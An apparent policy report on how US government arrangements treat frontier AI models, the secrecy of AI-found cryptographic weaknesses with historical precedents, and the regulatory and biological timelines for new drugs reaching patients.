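Critics on the left and the right describe the new arrangements as de facto licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Anthropic's experience is a warning to companies that might resist. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangements a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

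A licensing system normally requires a company to get permission before it acts and penalizes it for acting without permission. The events of June and early July came close to this. OpenAI waited for permission to launch GPT-5.6 widely, and Lutnick wrote publicly that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated two companies between 12 June and 9 July, but there is little evidence of a continuing system. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days before the directive without needing a licence, and OpenAI never tested what would happen if it said no. The framework doesn't cover open-weight models, and the Accord of September relies on the companies to check themselves. The term would be right if the government blocked a model because its developer had skipped the review, but it would look wrong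 if a company released a qualifying model without offering it for review and the government did nothing.

An ordinary licensing law would give companies published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a way to appeal. Without these, officials can more easily favour their friends. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute fears that letting officials help choose trusted partners could invite "weaponization" against companies that have fallen out with the administration. His suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon when the directive arrived. But the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

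### What the November election may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, as Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported. They take over in January 2027 and will then control the committees and their subpoenas. A committee could demand the unpublished framework, though the classified benchmark would probably stay secret. House Democrats have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*

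New laws will be harder to pass, though Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. The morning after the election, he wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Even then, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 Senate votes most bills require. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Trump's administration has opposed binding safety rules, and Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing. But 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation of AI, and some bills, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, have support in both parties.

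Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits of models before release, enforceable safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Such a law would delay every model it covered, whereas in June officials delayed only the ones that alarmed them. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review and possibly a congressional override. That would make it harder for the president to shut down a model by private letter, but much easier than it is today to defend a longer restriction in court, because Congress would have authorised it. Neither law seems likely to pass before 2029 unless a serious AI accident changes some Republicans' minds.

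The election may restrict AI sooner through limits on data centres. Hashim reports that voters passed more than 30 local and state measures against them. He also reports that Goldman Sachs expected short-term moratoria to affect perhaps 45% of the planned growth in US capacity. If that happens, a company with a superhuman scientific AI might be allowed to release it but unable to run as many copies as it wanted.

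## Whether governments can keep scientific findings secret

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies were withholding the details. US law gives the government few ways to force a private company to keep such a finding secret. In this case the government seems to have relied mostly on the companies' cooperation.

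### What the secrecy laws cover

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government keep inventions secret when their inventors apply for patents. Patent office staff show sensitive applications to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and a few other agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, even if the inventor never took government money. The order lasts up to a year, or longer in wartime, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it risks two years in prison and the loss of the patent, while one who obeys can claim compensation. The Federation of American Scientists, which collects the patent office's figures, counted just over 6,000 orders in force in fiscal 2022. Secrecy can delay a patent for decades. The codebreaker William Friedman applied for a patent on a cipher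 system in 1933, and the patent office granted it in 2000, 31 years after his death.

The act is weakest for the findings that officials would most want to suppress. If a company finds a codebreaking method and never applies for a patent, the agencies have nothing to review, and pure mathematics can't be patented anyway. The developer of a new heart drug would almost certainly want a patent, but no agency has much reason to hide one.

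The Atomic Energy Act goes further, restricting all information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret", because the restriction applies from the moment somebody thinks of it. The government has declassified most of what a power company needs to know about reactors, but a better way to enrich uranium would be secret immediately. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser enrichment process that a private Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed.

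For most other science, officials would have to use ordinary classification. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets them classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it. This gives them no power over a proof that a company finds with its own model and money. The order also forbids them to classify basic research with no clear relation to national security.

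National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, protects fundamental research at universities and laboratories that take federal funding. Under the directive, the results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Officials who want to control such research must classify it rather than restrict it informally, unless a statute allows otherwise. But the directive excludes proprietary research, so it does little for an AI company. A president can also replace it without Congress.

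A company can give up much of its freedom to publish when it signs a government contract. If it looks for codebreaking methods for the National Security Agency (NSA), it is producing information for the government, so officials can classify what it finds.

### Four earlier attempts

In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish their experiments on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it published evidence that each fission releases several neutrons, which made a chain reaction plausible. Within days two scientists in Hamburg told the German army that a new explosive might be possible.

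American physicists had more success with secrecy from 1940, when Gregory Breit organised a committee to review fission papers submitted to journals. The committee had no legal power, but authors agreed to delay publication, and the journals recorded when each paper had arrived so that nobody lost credit. Germany never built a bomb, though the withheld papers were probably not the main reason. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed that American journals had stopped printing fission research and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Soviet spies obtained much of what the Americans had kept secret, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

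*United States v. The Progressive* tested the born-secret rule. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland used public sources and interviews to write an article for *The Progressive*, a small magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication because wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. While the magazine was appealing, people found declassified weapons reports on the open shelves of a government library, and in September a newspaper printed another man's letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the government may censor an idea that a private citizen worked out alone.

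The NSA's dispute with academic cryptographers began after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages, in 1976. In 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing such work might break arms-export rules. The following year, the government issued secrecy orders that stopped a Wisconsin professor, George Davida, from publishing details of a cipher device and a group of inventors in Seattle from selling a voice scrambler. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked academics for a compromise. In 1981 a study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, while remaining free to ignore its advice. Some researchers sent their papers,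 but open research kept growing.

By 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December an expert board advising the US government recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals delayed publication, and flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year. But nobody had a workable system for giving the missing details only to scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his paper to the journal. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

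### When secrecy held

| Case | Who could find it | What it took to use it | Were the authors willing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers | A small number of physics groups | Scarce materials and huge factories | Mostly, from 1940 | Journals stayed silent through the war; spies got much of the information |
| *The Progressive* | A journalist with public sources | Scarce materials and a working atomic bomb | No | Secrecy lasted about eight months |
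| Academic cryptography | Able mathematicians anywhere | A computer | A few accepted voluntary review | Open research continued |
| H5N1 papers | A few virology laboratories | A specialised laboratory | They agreed to wait | Full publication after about six months |

Whether a finding stayed out of print depended mostly on whether its authors agreed to withhold it. Breit's committee, which had no legal power, achieved more than the government did with a court order against *The Progressive*. If secrecy fails, the need for costly materials limits the damage. People who read Morland's article in *The Progressive* still couldn't build a hydrogen bomb without those materials.

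How long a secret is worth keeping depends mostly on how many others could make the same discovery. Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. The agency kept the work secret until 1997, but American academics had independently published the same ideas by 1977. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers and, after talking to the NSA, agreed to keep it secret. The company did so for about 16 years, until two Israeli academics discovered the method independently and published it.

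If only one or two companies had a superhuman scientific AI, officials would need to persuade very few people to stay silent. Each later company with a comparable model could make the same discovery independently, and might take a week where outsiders had previously taken years. Secrecy would probably be easiest in the first months and much harder after that.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

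Anthropic published its models' earlier results in cryptography. In July 2026 it released two attacks found by Mythos, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other on a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher (*some notes about anthropics new results*, 2026). Neither attack affected a system in use. Another team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had independently attacked HAWK with a different mathematical method (*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, 2026).

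In November Anthropic had new results about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. It shared them with the US government and, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, with outside cryptographers on 16 November. A review group of 21 cryptographers concluded that the main attack was no practical threat. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* reports that the attack would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Anthropic published four papers on 30 November.

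Keeping even these harmless results quiet for two weeks was hard. Rumours spread that AI had broken RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and banking. According to thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a man who said he had been briefed posted a scrambled version of the main paper's title the day before publication, and somebody unscrambled it by the next morning.

The companies had also made more serious findings. On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum standards, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The same day, the NSA, the government's cyber-defence agency and the White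 House cyber office issued the joint assessment that there was no immediate, widespread threat.

That evening eight technology companies backed the government's advice. The head of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something", and called it a big deal, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but said there was no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. So people at Cloudflare and in the British government knew something about the secret within days of the first public notice.

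The fullest confirmed account is the joint statement OpenAI and Anthropic published on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect the government's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies told the government promptly and have consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

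The statement describes restrictions set by the companies themselves and doesn't identify the findings as classified. The arrangement resembles the voluntary review of 1981, except that the NSA now has two companies to consult instead of a whole academic field.

The secrecy harmed people who knew nothing about the findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and that mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, blamed Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the lattice papers quiet for causing "unnecessary panic". Knodel instead wished that people had waited patiently for the disclosure (*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, 2026). Glazer's argument is stronger for the lattice papers, which turned out to be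 safe to publish. It applies much less to the undisclosed findings, because publishing those could help an attacker.

### The reported request to pause research

On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop researching cryptography and to confine any future work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request by the next day (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin* (Lausson, 2026) also dates the report to 3 December and places the request in the preceding weeks.

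Faisal writes that the report rests on a single outlet, but Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, writes that the *Financial Times* also reported it. The *Financial Times* also cited two people who said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048. The joint statement two days later didn't mention a request, so it neither confirmed nor contradicted the report.

OpenAI may already have limited the research itself. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

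If the *Times* is right, this was a new kind of state containment. In June officials limited who could use finished models, whereas here the NSA reportedly tried to limit what researchers asked an unreleased one. This was a request rather than an order, and it isn't publicly known whether the companies agreed. Any company that did set up a team to work with the NSA would keep control of its findings if it only consulted the agency, but the government could classify the results of research the company did for the agency.

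The agency has its own reasons to want control. It has to both protect American communications and break foreign ones, so it benefits from some weaknesses that other people don't know about. According to the *Times*, it has spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and has closely guarded the results. No public evidence shows that these reasons motivated the request.

### Would a pause stop adversaries?

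According to the companies' joint statement, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies' own experience supports her argument, since two laboratories made similar finds within months of each other. The parallel attacks on HAWK and the history of GCHQ and IBM also suggest that several people tend to find a cryptographic weakness once the tools for finding it exist.

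But two American companies aren't representative of the world's adversaries. They have some of the best models, abundant computing power and staff who read the same papers. They also haven't said that they found the *same* weaknesses. Their experience shows that a frontier company could find such weaknesses in 2026, but it doesn't show when a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group will be able to find them.

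An adversary can steal a finding instead of discovering it. The best argument for a pause is that an American laboratory can't leak a discovery it never makes. The example below uses invented figures to show when this matters. Suppose existing plans would replace the vulnerable encryption in four years. If the laboratories keep working, they find the weakness after six months, and their warning speeds up the replacement, which finishes two years after the warning. The table shows for how many months an adversary could use the weakness before the replacement is complete.

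| When the adversary would find it alone | Laboratories pause | Laboratories continue, no theft | Laboratories continue, immediate theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| After 5 years | 0 | 0 | 24 |

If an adversary is two years from finding the weakness, continuing the research is better than pausing it unless theft is certain, and even then it is no worse. If the adversary is five years away, continuing only adds a risk of theft, because everyone would have replaced the encryption in time anyway. Goldwasser's objection therefore depends on how soon adversaries could find the weakness. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind the best closed ones, adversaries could find it fairly soon, and a long pause would probably be a mistake.

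The calculation leaves out messages that adversaries have already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read once they can, and new encryption can't protect those copies. An earlier warning would at least reduce how much they collect from now on.

The objection is much weaker against withholding a method the laboratories have already found. Publishing it would help attackers long before most organisations had replaced their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, while officials in the United States and elsewhere have been aiming for 2031. A few months of secrecy would help the quickest organisations a lot but make little difference to the slowest.

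Withholding the methods also makes it harder for outside cryptographers to help. The review group that examined the lattice papers urged AI companies to share which attacks they had tried, which systems had withstood them and how much effort they had spent. A company could tell the public which systems had survived without revealing how it broke the others, although that list would show attackers where to look. Even the announcement of 2 December gave adversaries a reason to search, much as the absence of papers in journals had alerted Flyorov.

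OpenAI and Anthropic are also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could affect far more researchers than keeping one finding secret. Much of modern cryptography relies on number theory, so a mathematician's ordinary question can look like the first step of an attack. If Chen gave the order that The Information describes, then about six weeks after OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, some of its own researchers could no longer ask its models certain mathematical questions.

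## How long a medicine takes to reach patients

Officials have little reason to keep a new heart drug secret, but patients would still wait years for it. The US biotechnology trade association BIO (2021) calculated that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from the start of their first human trial to approval. Only 7.9% of the drugs that began such trials won approval.

### From molecule to prescription

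Drug companies discard most candidates before any person takes them. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* cites an estimate by European drugmakers that only one or two of every 10,000 substances made in laboratories become medicines. Researchers test promising substances in animals, first for signs that they work and then for safety in several species. In the United States, the company then sends its results and a trial plan to the drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company may start testing in people after 30 days unless the agency objects.

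Phase I trials mainly test safety and dosage, usually in a small number of healthy volunteers. In Phase II, patients with the disease take the drug, and researchers see whether it seems to work. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results are good, the company applies for approval. Insurers and health services then decide whether to pay, and doctors decide whether to prescribe.

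The table uses BIO's data for 2011 to 2020, which cover 9,704 development programmes. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* breaks the 10.5 years down by phase. The figures for animal testing come from a 2010 estimate by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drugmaker Eli Lilly.

| Stage | Typical length | Candidates that go on | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and laboratory safety tests | 1 year | 69% | Biology, making enough of the drug |
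| Permission to test in people | 30 days | Most | State review |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% | Raising the dose in steps, recruitment |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% | Recruitment, waiting for outcomes, raising money |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% | Recruitment, waiting for outcomes, contracts with hospitals |
| Agency review | 1.3 years | 91% | State review, the company's replies to questions |
| Payment decisions | Weeks to years | Varies | Price negotiations |
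| Use by doctors | Months to decades | Varies | Habit, training, marketing |

State review accounts for about an eighth of the 10.5 years. BIO's averages don't divide the other 9.2 years by cause, but a current trial shows roughly how such time is spent. Rentosertib, which AI helped to design, is a drug for a fatal lung disease. Each patient in its Phase III trial receives treatment for 52 weeks. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), reports that the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial starts, even under favourable conditions. So waiting to see how the drug affects patients takes between a quarter and a third of that period. The rest goes on opening hospital sites, finding patients, analysing the data and getting through review.

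Raising money also causes delays. A full programme of trials for a new molecule costs between $161 million and $4.54 billion, according to *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*. Small companies often have to find investors or a larger partner before they can begin the next phase.

The failure rates are less certain than the table suggests. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) put the chance that a drug entering Phase I is eventually approved at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023. Wong, Siah and Lo's *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2018) put it at 13.8%, using data on more than 21,000 compounds. The second figure is higher partly because Wong, Siah and Lo inferred trials missing from the records. By either estimate, most drugs fail, and the largest share fail in Phase II, where researchers first learn whether the drug helps patients.

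A medicine may still be unavailable to patients after regulators approve it. In the European Union, new medicines became available an average of 578 days after approval, according to a 2024 survey for EFPIA, the European drugmakers' association. Some drugs also need action by other authorities. If the FDA approves Compass Pathways' psilocybin treatment for depression, the Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states must reschedule the drug before the company can sell it, as Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) explains.

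Doctors can be slow to prescribe even a cheap, proven pill. A large trial had shown by 1982 that beta blockers save lives after a heart attack. Yet a study of elderly patients in New Jersey found that only 21% of those eligible received them between 1987 and 1992. Amodei observes that medicines generally come into use once companies develop them. This is true in the long run, but many patients could die in the meantime.

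### What instant discovery would save

Paul and colleagues estimate that discovery, from choosing a biological target to settling on a molecule, takes about 4.5 years. Adding a year of animal tests and BIO's 10.5 years gives a total of 16 years. The table below shows the effect of making discovery instantaneous, then also halving the failure rate at every later stage, then also halving the agency's review time.

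The last column also includes the years spent on candidates that fail. The calculation multiplies the length of each stage by the share of candidates that reach it, adds the results, and divides the total by the share of candidates that win approval. It assumes that every candidate needs its own discovery work and that failures take as long as successes at each stage.

| Change | Years for one drug that succeeds | Years saved by this step | Years of work per approved drug, including failures |
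|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | – | 162 |
| Instant discovery | 11.5 | 4.5 | 79 |
| Half the failure rate as well | 11.5 | 0 | 23 |
| Half the review time as well | 10.85 | 0.65 | 22 |

Halving the failure rate at each stage would raise a drug's chance of approval from 7.9% to about 37% when it enters Phase I, though a successful drug would arrive no sooner. If companies test ten drugs for the same disease at once, the chance that at least one is approved rises from 56% to 99%, assuming the drugs fail independently. But ten Alzheimer's drugs aimed at the same wrong target would probably all fail.

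Halving the time spent on regulatory review would save less than eight months, while halving the length of the three trial phases would save 4.6 years, about seven times as much. Review is one of the shorter stages, so it is not the main cause of delay, although officials also influence how long the trials must be.

### Operation Warp Speed

The Covid vaccines came close to a real test of how long a medicine takes to reach patients when its discovery is instant. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on their vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but authorisation took another 11 months. They could design it so quickly because researchers had already spent years studying messenger RNA and the spike proteins of related coronaviruses.

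| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the viral sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the NIH choose their vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 15 May | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed | 125 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large final trials | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer reports that its vaccine is more than 90% effective | 303 |
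| 20 November | Pfizer applies for emergency authorisation | 314 |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 335 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises Moderna's vaccine | 342 |

Moderna and Pfizer saved years on their Covid vaccines by overlapping steps that are normally done one after another. Moderna used early results from its small trial to start its large one, and Pfizer put all three trial phases into a single plan. Factories made doses while the trials were running. The FDA's final review of Pfizer's application took only 21 days.

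Drug companies normally wait for good results before building production lines, because most of their candidates fail. For covid vaccines, the US government removed much of the financial risk. It gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and in August 2020 agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own research, but the government promised it $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine.

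Money couldn't shorten the time the biology took. Volunteers needed two doses three or four weeks apart. Enough of them then had to catch Covid for researchers to compare the vaccine and placebo groups, and Pfizer's final analysis included 170 cases among more than 40,000 people. The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months after their last dose. Those two months were nearly half of the 137 days between the start of Pfizer's large trial and authorisation.

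Governments have seldom repeated the programme because few diseases spread as fast as COVID-19 or qualify for emergency authorisation. Emergency authorisation requires a declared emergency but less evidence than ordinary approval, which Pfizer's vaccine did not receive until August 2021. Political support also faded. The Biden administration started a $5 billion successor, Project NextGen, in 2023, but in August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. A government could still pay for factories early and overlap trials for a promising cancer drug, but it would have to accept losing most of the money when drugs failed.

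### Faster reviews and fewer trials

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, launched a programme of national priority vouchers for drugs that served goals such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. A voucher was supposed to cut review from 10–12 months to one or two. The agency approved the lung cancer drug Hernexeos 44 days after its application (FDA, 2026). This was a favourable case, because the FDA had already approved the drug for other patients and given it priority review, which normally takes six to eight months. The agency rejected another voucher drug, bitopertin, after four months, according to BioSpace's *Boehringer Wins Speedy Lung Cancer Approval Under Commissioner's Priority Program* (2026).

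Twelve of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval by mid-November 2026. But the FDA had issued no new vouchers since Makary left in May, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the programme. BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, which relays that report, quotes an FDA spokesperson saying that work on the programme was continuing. Nine drugs still in the programme might have to go through standard review. Even a voucher that worked perfectly would save less than one year out of 10.5.

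Makary also announced in February 2026 that the FDA would by default require one rigorous trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two trials. The second trial guards against flukes. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial, but only about a 0.06% chance in both. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace (*It's Official*, 2026) that he had worked on drugs that did very well in their first study and less well in their second.

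The change probably affects fewer drugs than it seems to. Over the previous five years, the FDA approved about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs on a single study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Janet Woodcock, who led the agency's drug centre for more than 20 years, expected the policy to matter mainly for common diseases. It may also save more money than time, since companies often run the two trials simultaneously. A pivotal trial can cost $30–150 million, according to an article by Makary and a colleague quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*.

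By July it was unclear how firm the policy was. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reported that the agency's acting head had retreated from policies Makary announced in journal articles. On 1 December the agency again had an acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, and some analysts expected it to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term, according to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. A company planning a ten-year programme can't rely on a shortcut that may end when the official who introduced it leaves.

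Makary told FDA staff to use AI as well. In June 2025 the agency introduced Elsa, an assistant that summarises documents and helps reviewers write. CNN reported the next month that some employees had found made-up studies in its output. The FDA has described individual tasks that became faster, but this is weak evidence of faster approvals, because a reviewer who saves an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a company's answer.

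Other reforms concern the start of testing. In June 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a pilot in which outside institutions would help companies develop and review plans for first trials in people, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*. In July the health department published Operation Trialblazer, a wider plan to speed up early research. In Bilodeau (2026), *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, an AI company that works on clinical trials, called the plan a step in the right direction but warned that companies often design their trials poorly. It is too early to measure either proposal's effects.

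### One approval for many treatments

The FDA's "plausible mechanism" framework could matter more to a superhuman scientific AI than faster reviews. It covers treatments that correct the known cause of a disease so rare that an ordinary trial is impossible. Makary and his colleague Vinay Prasad introduced the idea in November 2025 with the case of Baby KJ, a child with a rare metabolic disorder who received a gene-editing therapy made only for him. The draft guidance of February 2026 keeps the existing approval standard and explains how a company can meet it with very few patients, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

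A second draft, issued on 27 October, would let one approval cover many versions of a gene-editing treatment. Suppose a company wins approval for a therapy that repairs one mutation in a gene, and 50 other mutations cause the same disease. According to Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026), the company could add versions for those mutations based on laboratory tests, usually without new clinical trials. It would have to define the permitted variations in advance. The FDA would still expect clinical data if laboratory results didn't reliably predict how a new version would behave in people.

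An AI that designed all 50 extra versions in a day would then need one set of trials rather than 51. The agency had just finished collecting comments on the October draft, so any saving is still a forecast. Beam Therapeutics, a gene-editing company that would gain from looking fast, aims to get the first version from first human trial to approval in four to five years instead of the usual eight to ten, according to BioSpace's *Reusing data could cut R&D costs and greatly increase gene editing's reach*.

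Most diseases aren't caused by a single faulty gene, so this approach wouldn't help a heart drug much. Patients also need someone to pay for treatments that can cost millions of dollars. The US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid is bringing state programmes together to negotiate prices, according to BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals*.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

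As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have approved a drug with an AI-designed molecule. But AI has helped find a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020 the company BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a treatment for Covid, and the FDA authorised that use nine months later. Doctors already knew a great deal about the pill's safety, as they would not with a newly designed molecule.

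Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closest to approval. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI, although its developers also relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules. In the head-to-head trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. Takeda, which owns the drug, says the FDA has accepted an application based on results from nearly 3,000 patients and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

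Rentosertib is a clearer case of AI discovery. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports on a Phase IIa trial of 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could blow out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could blow out 20.3 millilitres less. The result is encouraging but imprecise, because the trial was short and only 18 patients took the highest dose.

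The Phase III trial should settle whether the drug works. It is randomised, and neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the placebo. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) gives a target of 320 patients. All 47 centres are in China, and the first patient received a dose in September 2026. The main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over a year.

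On the lead investigator's timetable, rentosertib would be approved in 2029 or 2030. Insilico has said that it took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate molecule, roughly three years less than the Eli Lilly estimate. But people first took the drug in late 2021, so the human trials and review would take eight or nine years, only a little less than BIO's average.

It isn't yet clear that drugs discovered by AI are more likely to work. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished trials. Between 80% and 90% had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% of the roughly ten that had finished Phase II had succeeded there. AI may therefore have become good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties before becoming good at choosing which biological process to change. A superhuman scientific AI would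 have to get better at making that choice.

### Would better drugs need smaller trials?

The statistics support Amodei's claim that a drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is

n = 16/d²

where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal spread in results between patients. A drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, one with d = 0.4 needs 100, and one with d = 0.8 needs 25. Doubling the benefit cuts the trial to a quarter of its size. Recruiting becomes quicker and cheaper, though each patient may still need a year of treatment.

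Choosing the right patients also makes approval more likely. BIO found that between 2006 and 2015, programmes that used a biomarker to select patients had a 25.9% chance of getting from Phase I to approval, compared with 8.4% for the rest. Some of that gap is probably due to the kinds of disease that have good biomarkers, but the difference suggests that an AI that understood disease better could prevent many failures.

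A large benefit doesn't make rare side effects easier to find. If a side effect affects one patient in N, researchers must treat about 3N patients to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, so they need about 3,000 patients for one that affects one in 1,000. Even if all 320 patients in the rentosertib trial took the drug, researchers could miss a side effect that affects one in 200. Johnson & Johnson tested its Covid vaccine on about 44,000 people, but US officials paused its use in April 2021 after six of nearly seven million recipients developed a rare type of blood clot.

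Some harms also take time to appear, and adding patients doesn't make them appear sooner. For drugs that people take for years to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, including at least 100 for a full year. Regulators might eventually require less testing if an AI could predict side effects from a molecule's structure, but they would first want its predictions confirmed across many drugs, and those trials would take years.

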